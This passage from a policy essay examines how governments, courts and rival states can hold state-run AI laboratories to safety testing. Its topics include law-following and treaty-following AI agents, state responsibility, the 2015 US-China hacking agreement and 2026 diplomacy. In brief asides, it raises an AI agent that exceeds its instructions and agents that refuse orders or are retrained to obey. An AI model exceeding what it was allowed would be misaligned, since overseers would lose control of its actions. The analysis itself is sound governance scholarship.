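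Auditors and inspectors general, who investigate departments from the inside, can find out what a laboratory has failed to do. They cannot compel it to do anything, and a president can remove inspectors general, as Donald Trump did with about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Energy Department's. Legislatures have more power, but they have to keep using it. In 2021 Congress told the Energy Department and the nuclear safety board to agree in writing on how the board would get information. In 2026 the board complained that the department was no longer keeping to that agreement.

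Employees are often the first to know about a skipped test, and their employer can punish them for reporting it. In autumn 2026 the Energy Department celebrated the safety record of its clean-up contractor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Nine days later a labour judge found that the contractor had illegally retaliated against employees who raised workplace concerns, according to Bureaucracy Times' *DOE Celebrated Its Nuclear Cleanup Contractor's Safety Record* (2026). Whistleblowers need courts that will protect them and a press or legislature that will listen. Secrecy puts those at military laboratories in a worse position.

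Criminal law can punish officials personally, and their ministry cannot take the punishment for them. In 1989 a jury convicted three civilian managers at the US Army's chemical weapons laboratory in Aberdeen, Maryland, of handling hazardous waste illegally. An appeals court rejected their argument that the government's immunity covered them, but their sentences were only probation and community service. Prosecutors also work for the government, and they can decline to bring charges. In 1992 Rockwell, which had run the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million, but prosecutors charged no individuals.

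Criminal liability is a credible threat where prosecutors are independent of the ministry that runs the laboratory. China relies more on party discipline, which superiors can choose not to use. Prosecutors also need a clear rule to enforce. Waste law set out what the Aberdeen managers could not do, but few laws specify how much a laboratory must test an AI model.

### What governments require of their own AI developers

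American rules for government AI mostly cover its use. In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems before using them, assess their effects on people, and provide human oversight. An agency that could not comply had to stop using the system, unless its own chief AI officer granted a waiver. The memorandum exempted national security systems, and it probably imposes few requirements on a national laboratory that trains a model for outside scientists.

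In November 2025, an executive order launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to build scientific AI at the national laboratories. The order set deadlines and security standards, and its safeguards deal more with areas like classified information and cyber security than with what the models might do.

A January 2023 Defense Department directive required senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons systems before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary could waive the review for urgent military need. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, which prevents suppliers from adding restrictions beyond the law. In each case officials can waive the rule or decide for themselves what it means, which is what worried Wilson and Rachal.

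China's rules cover research more directly. Since December 2023, universities, research institutes and companies doing ethically sensitive AI research have had to set up ethics committees. Outside experts must also review some projects, including algorithms that can sway public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger people. But each institution has first responsibility for investigating its own breaches.

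State institutes that offer a chatbot to the public need the same approval as companies. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were among the first to get it, in August 2023. The technical standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, from subversion of the state to discrimination, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must pass. This gives developers a clear number to meet, as the COD target did. Because the standard mainly measures what a chatbot says, a developer could meet it with a model that is good at hacking.

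### AI systems that refuse illegal orders

Another approach is to build limits into the AI. *Law-Following AI*, a legal article, proposes that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer, should refuse to break the law for their employers. It contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would hurt their employer. A henchman working for a company that victims can sue would have reason to obey the law. It would have less reason when working for a government agency that is immune from lawsuits, so the article calls government the most important place to apply the proposal. Weil also thinks something like it will probably be necessary to restrain officials.

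The article proposes that the law place duties on AI agents and that developers train them to want to comply. Developers would not need to program in a list of rules, because current models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts. In government and other high-stakes settings, anyone deploying an agent would first have to show that it follows the law.

AI agents that refuse illegal orders would affect how carefully a laboratory tests its models only if the law required the tests. If the director then told an agent to publish an untested model, the agent would refuse, even if the fine did not deter the director. This protection would matter more as agents took over more of the laboratory's work.

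The article argues that the law can impose duties on an agent without treating it as a person or giving it rights, in reply to the objection that a machine cannot owe duties. The practical objections are more serious. The article leaves open which laws an agent should follow and whether it may ever take a legal risk. An agent may also lack the facts it needs, since an official could lie to it about a target or about whether a court had approved the surveillance. Developers cannot guarantee that a model will keep refusing under pressure, and whoever holds the model's weights can retrain it to obey.

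The government would also have to accept an agent that might refuse its orders. Legislators and courts in a democracy might insist on such an agent, and the article makes its case mainly for democracies, where elected legislatures give laws their legitimacy. Where leaders can change the law at will, a law-following agent would follow the new law.

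## Pressure and agreement between governments

A government that would not otherwise restrain its laboratory may do so if another government gives it a reason. Pressure on a government avoids two weaknesses of fines, because nobody reimburses a government for what it loses, and a government can order its laboratory to run safety tests. But no court can force a powerful government to comply, so other governments have to apply the pressure themselves and accept the losses it causes them.

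### When a laboratory's acts count as the state's

In international law, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaks one of its international obligations. The usual statement of the rules is the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), drafted by a United Nations body of legal experts. Governments have not turned it into a treaty, but international courts apply much of it as customary law. A laboratory's conduct can become the state's in four main ways:

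| The state is responsible if | Example |
|---|---|
| the laboratory is an organ of the state | A defence ministry's own laboratory, whatever it is doing |
| the law gives the laboratory public powers and it is using them | An institute that licenses other developers' models, when it grants a licence but not when it sells a chatbot |
| the laboratory acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | A private company that releases a model early because officials ordered it to |
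| the state adopts the conduct as its own afterwards | A government that endorses and continues a private group's hacking campaign |

A state organ's conduct counts as the state's own even if its staff disobey instructions, so a government could not excuse a military laboratory by blaming a rogue researcher. The same reasoning probably applies to an AI agent that exceeds its instructions.

Ownership matters much less for state responsibility than it does for immunity in American courts. The Berne Union's *State responsibility for acts of SOEs* explains that a state-owned company's conduct is only "exceptionally" attributable to the state, because international law treats the company as a separate legal person. Sberbank's sales of GigaChat are therefore not attributable to Russia unless officials use their control to bring about a particular act. Funding by itself is not enough either. In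 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for everything done by the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, although it had financed, trained and equipped them.

The rules on state responsibility partly fill the gap that state immunity leaves. Victims can often sue over a state company's sales but not over a military laboratory's hacking. Because the hacking is plainly the state's own act, the responsibility rules apply to it, but the victims' government would have to bring the claim.

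### Which obligation an untested model breaks

No treaty appears to require governments to test AI models before release, so a state institute that skips them may not be breaking any international rule. Some scholars think a general duty already exists. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states must act against a possible existential threat even without scientific consensus about it, and must investigate and prosecute those responsible when AI violates the right to life. No international court seems to have adopted this view.

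A narrower argument comes from older law. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned passing ships. By analogy, a government that knew its institute's model was dangerous and said nothing might be responsible for the harm the model caused abroad. That would give the government a reason to issue warnings, but perhaps also a reason not to look for dangers. Ramakrishnan raises the same objection to liability for companies.

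A responsible state must stop the conduct and, if circumstances require, guarantee that it will not happen again. It must also repair the injury by restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or, where neither is sufficient, acknowledging the breach or apologising. It does not owe punitive damages. Restoration would be impossible once an institute had published a model's weights.

In the running example, a state would order the tests only if it expected to pay more than 62.5 percent of such claims, the same threshold as for an institute that hopes to plead immunity. Few governments would expect to pay that often. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented, and neither China nor Russia accepts its jurisdiction in general. The United States withdrew its general acceptance after Nicaragua sued it. Albania lost a case there in 1949 and did not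 agree to pay until 1992.

### What an injured state may do

An injured state can take countermeasures, which means suspending one of its own obligations to the responsible state. It might, for example, stop honouring an agreement on scientific cooperation. The International Law Commission limits countermeasures in several ways:

- They may aim only to make the other state meet its obligations, not to punish it.
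- They must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.
- They may not involve the threat or use of force, or violate fundamental human rights.
- The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, unless it needs to act urgently to protect its rights.
- They must end once the other state complies.

The last rule gives the target a reason to comply, unlike the American blacklisting of Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

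Governments can apply most pressure over AI without justifying it as a countermeasure. Refusing to sell chips or barring a model from official devices usually breaks no promise to the other state, so a government can do either without proving a breach. Import bans are harder to justify because trade agreements restrict them, though these agreements have exceptions for national security.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

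The best-documented case of one government's threats changing another's technological conduct concerns Chinese hacking. In the early 2010s, groups linked to China's army broke into American companies and stole their trade secrets. American prosecutors charged five army officers in May 2014, but had little prospect of putting them on trial.

In April 2015 Barack Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on hackers and on companies that knowingly used the trade secrets they stole. At the end of August, the Washington Post reported that officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had benefited. A senior Chinese security official flew to Washington to negotiate before Xi Jinping's state visit in September. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of business secrets by hacking to give its companies an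 advantage. The United States did not impose the sanctions.

The security company FireEye studied 262 break-ins by groups it believed to be Chinese and reported in June 2016 that such break-ins had dropped by about 90 percent in two years.

The cause of the decline is disputed. FireEye's numbers began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, although the steepest drop came in the months just before it. The criminal charges may have started the decline. Xi was also reorganising the army and pursuing corrupt officers, which would have made it harder for military hackers to take on private work. FireEye could count only what it detected, so if China moved the work from the army to more skilled hackers at its Ministry of State Security, some of the fall would be due to better concealment.

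The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement, but that attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and China may have thought that keeping to the agreement would no longer spare its companies from penalties.

### Threatening the companies that benefit

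In 2015 the United States threatened Chinese companies, although the Chinese army did most of the hacking. The officers had nothing in the United States to lose, but the companies wanted foreign customers and banks, and the Chinese government wanted the companies to succeed. The demand was also limited, since China could meet it without giving up spying for national security.

The same method could work on an AI laboratory whose models other companies use. Suppose three phone makers install the institute's model on handsets they sell abroad, and each would lose 50 million euros if foreign governments barred those handsets. With a 0.4 chance of a ban, their combined expected loss is 60 million. Even if the ministry counted only a quarter of that as its own loss, it would weigh 15 million against the tests' cost of 10 million. It would order the tests unless it valued avoiding the three-month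 delay at more than 5 million.

This kind of threat is harder to use when the model is free, because many of the companies that benefit from the model may be in the country making the threat. Companies may also have installed the model without knowing that the institute had skipped its tests. The 2015 threat, by contrast, concerned companies that knew the secrets were stolen.

### Certifying countries

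In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a permanent version of this pressure in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual developers, and a country would qualify by adopting and enforcing agreed rules. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. If a government exempted its own laboratory, all its exporters could then lose trade.

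Aviation has a similar system. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates how well foreign governments supervise their airlines. When it downgraded India in January 2014, Indian airlines, including the state-owned Air India, could not add flights to the United States. India hired more inspectors and regained the top rating in April 2015.

The main weakness is that members might not enforce the ban against a large economy. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but declined Ukraine's repeated requests to add it to a blacklist that consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Banning goods from China or the United States would cost members far more than grounding a few new flights. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which goods AI had helped to make. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so it leaves out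 military laboratories, which are the hardest to reach by other means.

### Restraint that rivals can check

Rival governments could instead agree to hold back together, for example by not training models above a certain size without agreed tests. Suppose cheating is worth *g* to a government, the rival detects it with probability *d*, and the rival then abandons its own restraint, which costs the cheat *L*. Keeping the agreement pays when

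*g* < *d* × *L*

This has the same form as Becker's condition, but nobody has to collect the penalty, because the penalty is that the rival resumes its programme. A government that cares only about staying ahead would feel that loss in full. If cheating is worth 300 million euros and losing the rival's restraint would cost a billion, the agreement holds as long as the chance of detection is above 30 percent.

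The value of *d* depends on inspections. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no provision for them, and the Soviet Union built a large secret weapons programme behind Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles put inspectors at missile sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991.

Inspectors could count AI chips and check records of what ran on them. But limits on models are harder to verify than limits on missiles, because better training methods reduce the number of chips a cheating government needs to hide. Governments would also worry that inspectors might steal their laboratories' methods.

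*Treaty-Following AI*, from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes that states deploy AI agents that refuse to break the treaties their governments have signed. A government could offer to use these agents as a commitment that partly enforces itself. Its rivals would still need to know that it was using the agents they had examined and had no others.

### Chips in exchange for a slower pace

The institute has also published a paper on trading access to chips for commitments on the pace of AI development. Such a trade would resemble the American arrangement with G42 in Abu Dhabi, but the buyer would promise to limit what it builds as well as who can use the chips.

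The seller takes the greater risk. It cannot take the chips back once it has shipped them, and they would help the buyer move faster if the buyer broke its promise. The seller could limit its loss by delivering the chips in instalments, as Libya did with its payments to the Lockerbie families. Renting out computing power would limit the loss further, because the seller could switch off access the same day. The American rule of November 2026 restricts that kind of rental, so the US government would have to license it.

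China may not want the chips the United States is willing to sell. After Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy and that there had been few Chinese orders, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Offering better chips would win a bigger concession from China, but those chips would also do more damage if China broke the deal. Such a deal is also not part of the two governments' new Board of Trade, which appears to leave out advanced chips, AI and export controls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

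### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that great powers already deter one another from seeking AI dominance. A state that saw a rival about to pull decisively ahead could sabotage its training runs with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. They called this deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They recommended that governments make the threat clearer and build data centres away from cities.

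The threat of sabotage or attack suits mission-driven laboratories, since it endangers the programme itself and no ministry can insure against it. It also requires no agreement. But a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas nobody knows at what point an AI programme becomes decisive. A government may therefore wait too long and fail to deter its rival, or strike too early and risk a war over an ordinary model. The damage from sabotage also may not last. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran had installed about 19,000 by 2013.

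Bombing a data centre would break the international ban on using force unless it was done in self-defence, and a state could not justify it as a countermeasure. A cyberattack could count as a countermeasure only if the rival had already broken a legal obligation. A threat to bomb a laboratory for skipping 10 million euros' worth of tests would not be credible, so threats of attack can at most deter a bid for dominance.

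### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials were discussing AI regularly by late 2026. In September, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both plans (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

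Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to the demand in the running example, but sharing methods does not oblige anyone to use them. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

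Bessent said the presidents had also agreed, at the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. He described no way of checking this, and the agreement covers how armies use AI, not how laboratories build it. At the same gathering, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

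China has its own reasons to want some rules. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, written after a summit in May, one contributor argued that Beijing fears American companies will build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China while Chinese networks stay exposed. The contributor expected China to speed up its work on AI agents regardless. The next Trump–Xi meeting is due at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

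### The "Manchester Compact"

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants governments to agree that:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
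- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Independent checks would cover a state laboratory if "developers" includes governments, which Burnham did not specify. A cyber security bill that Burnham is promoting at home suggests some hesitation about including them. It toughens fines for essential services, but the government has promised only to review whether to cover its own services.

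The announcement included no penalties, and G20 leaders' statements are not binding. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, but not Switzerland or the United Arab Emirates. American support is also doubtful. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said Washington had hollowed out the agenda of this year's summit. Britain intends to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, 2026), so failure at the G20 could also delay British rules.

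The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, comes closest to a binding agreement. It covers public authorities directly and exempts national defence. A government that broke it after ratifying would be responsible under international law, but the convention relies on reports and meetings of its members instead of penalties. Switzerland has signed it, but China and Russia have not.

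### Promises by the laboratories themselves

Some state-backed developers have made commitments directly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers, including G42, Zhipu and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks below limits they had set. In 2025 METR, an independent evaluator, counted 12 companies that had published such frameworks. G42 was one of them, but Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute were not. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had not signed in Seoul, published a framework in July 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI.

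The Seoul commitments carry no penalty for breaches and let signatories set their own limits, so compliance depends on each laboratory's concern for its reputation. G42 could become an exception and face a penalty if Washington made the company's future chip licences depend on following its published framework.
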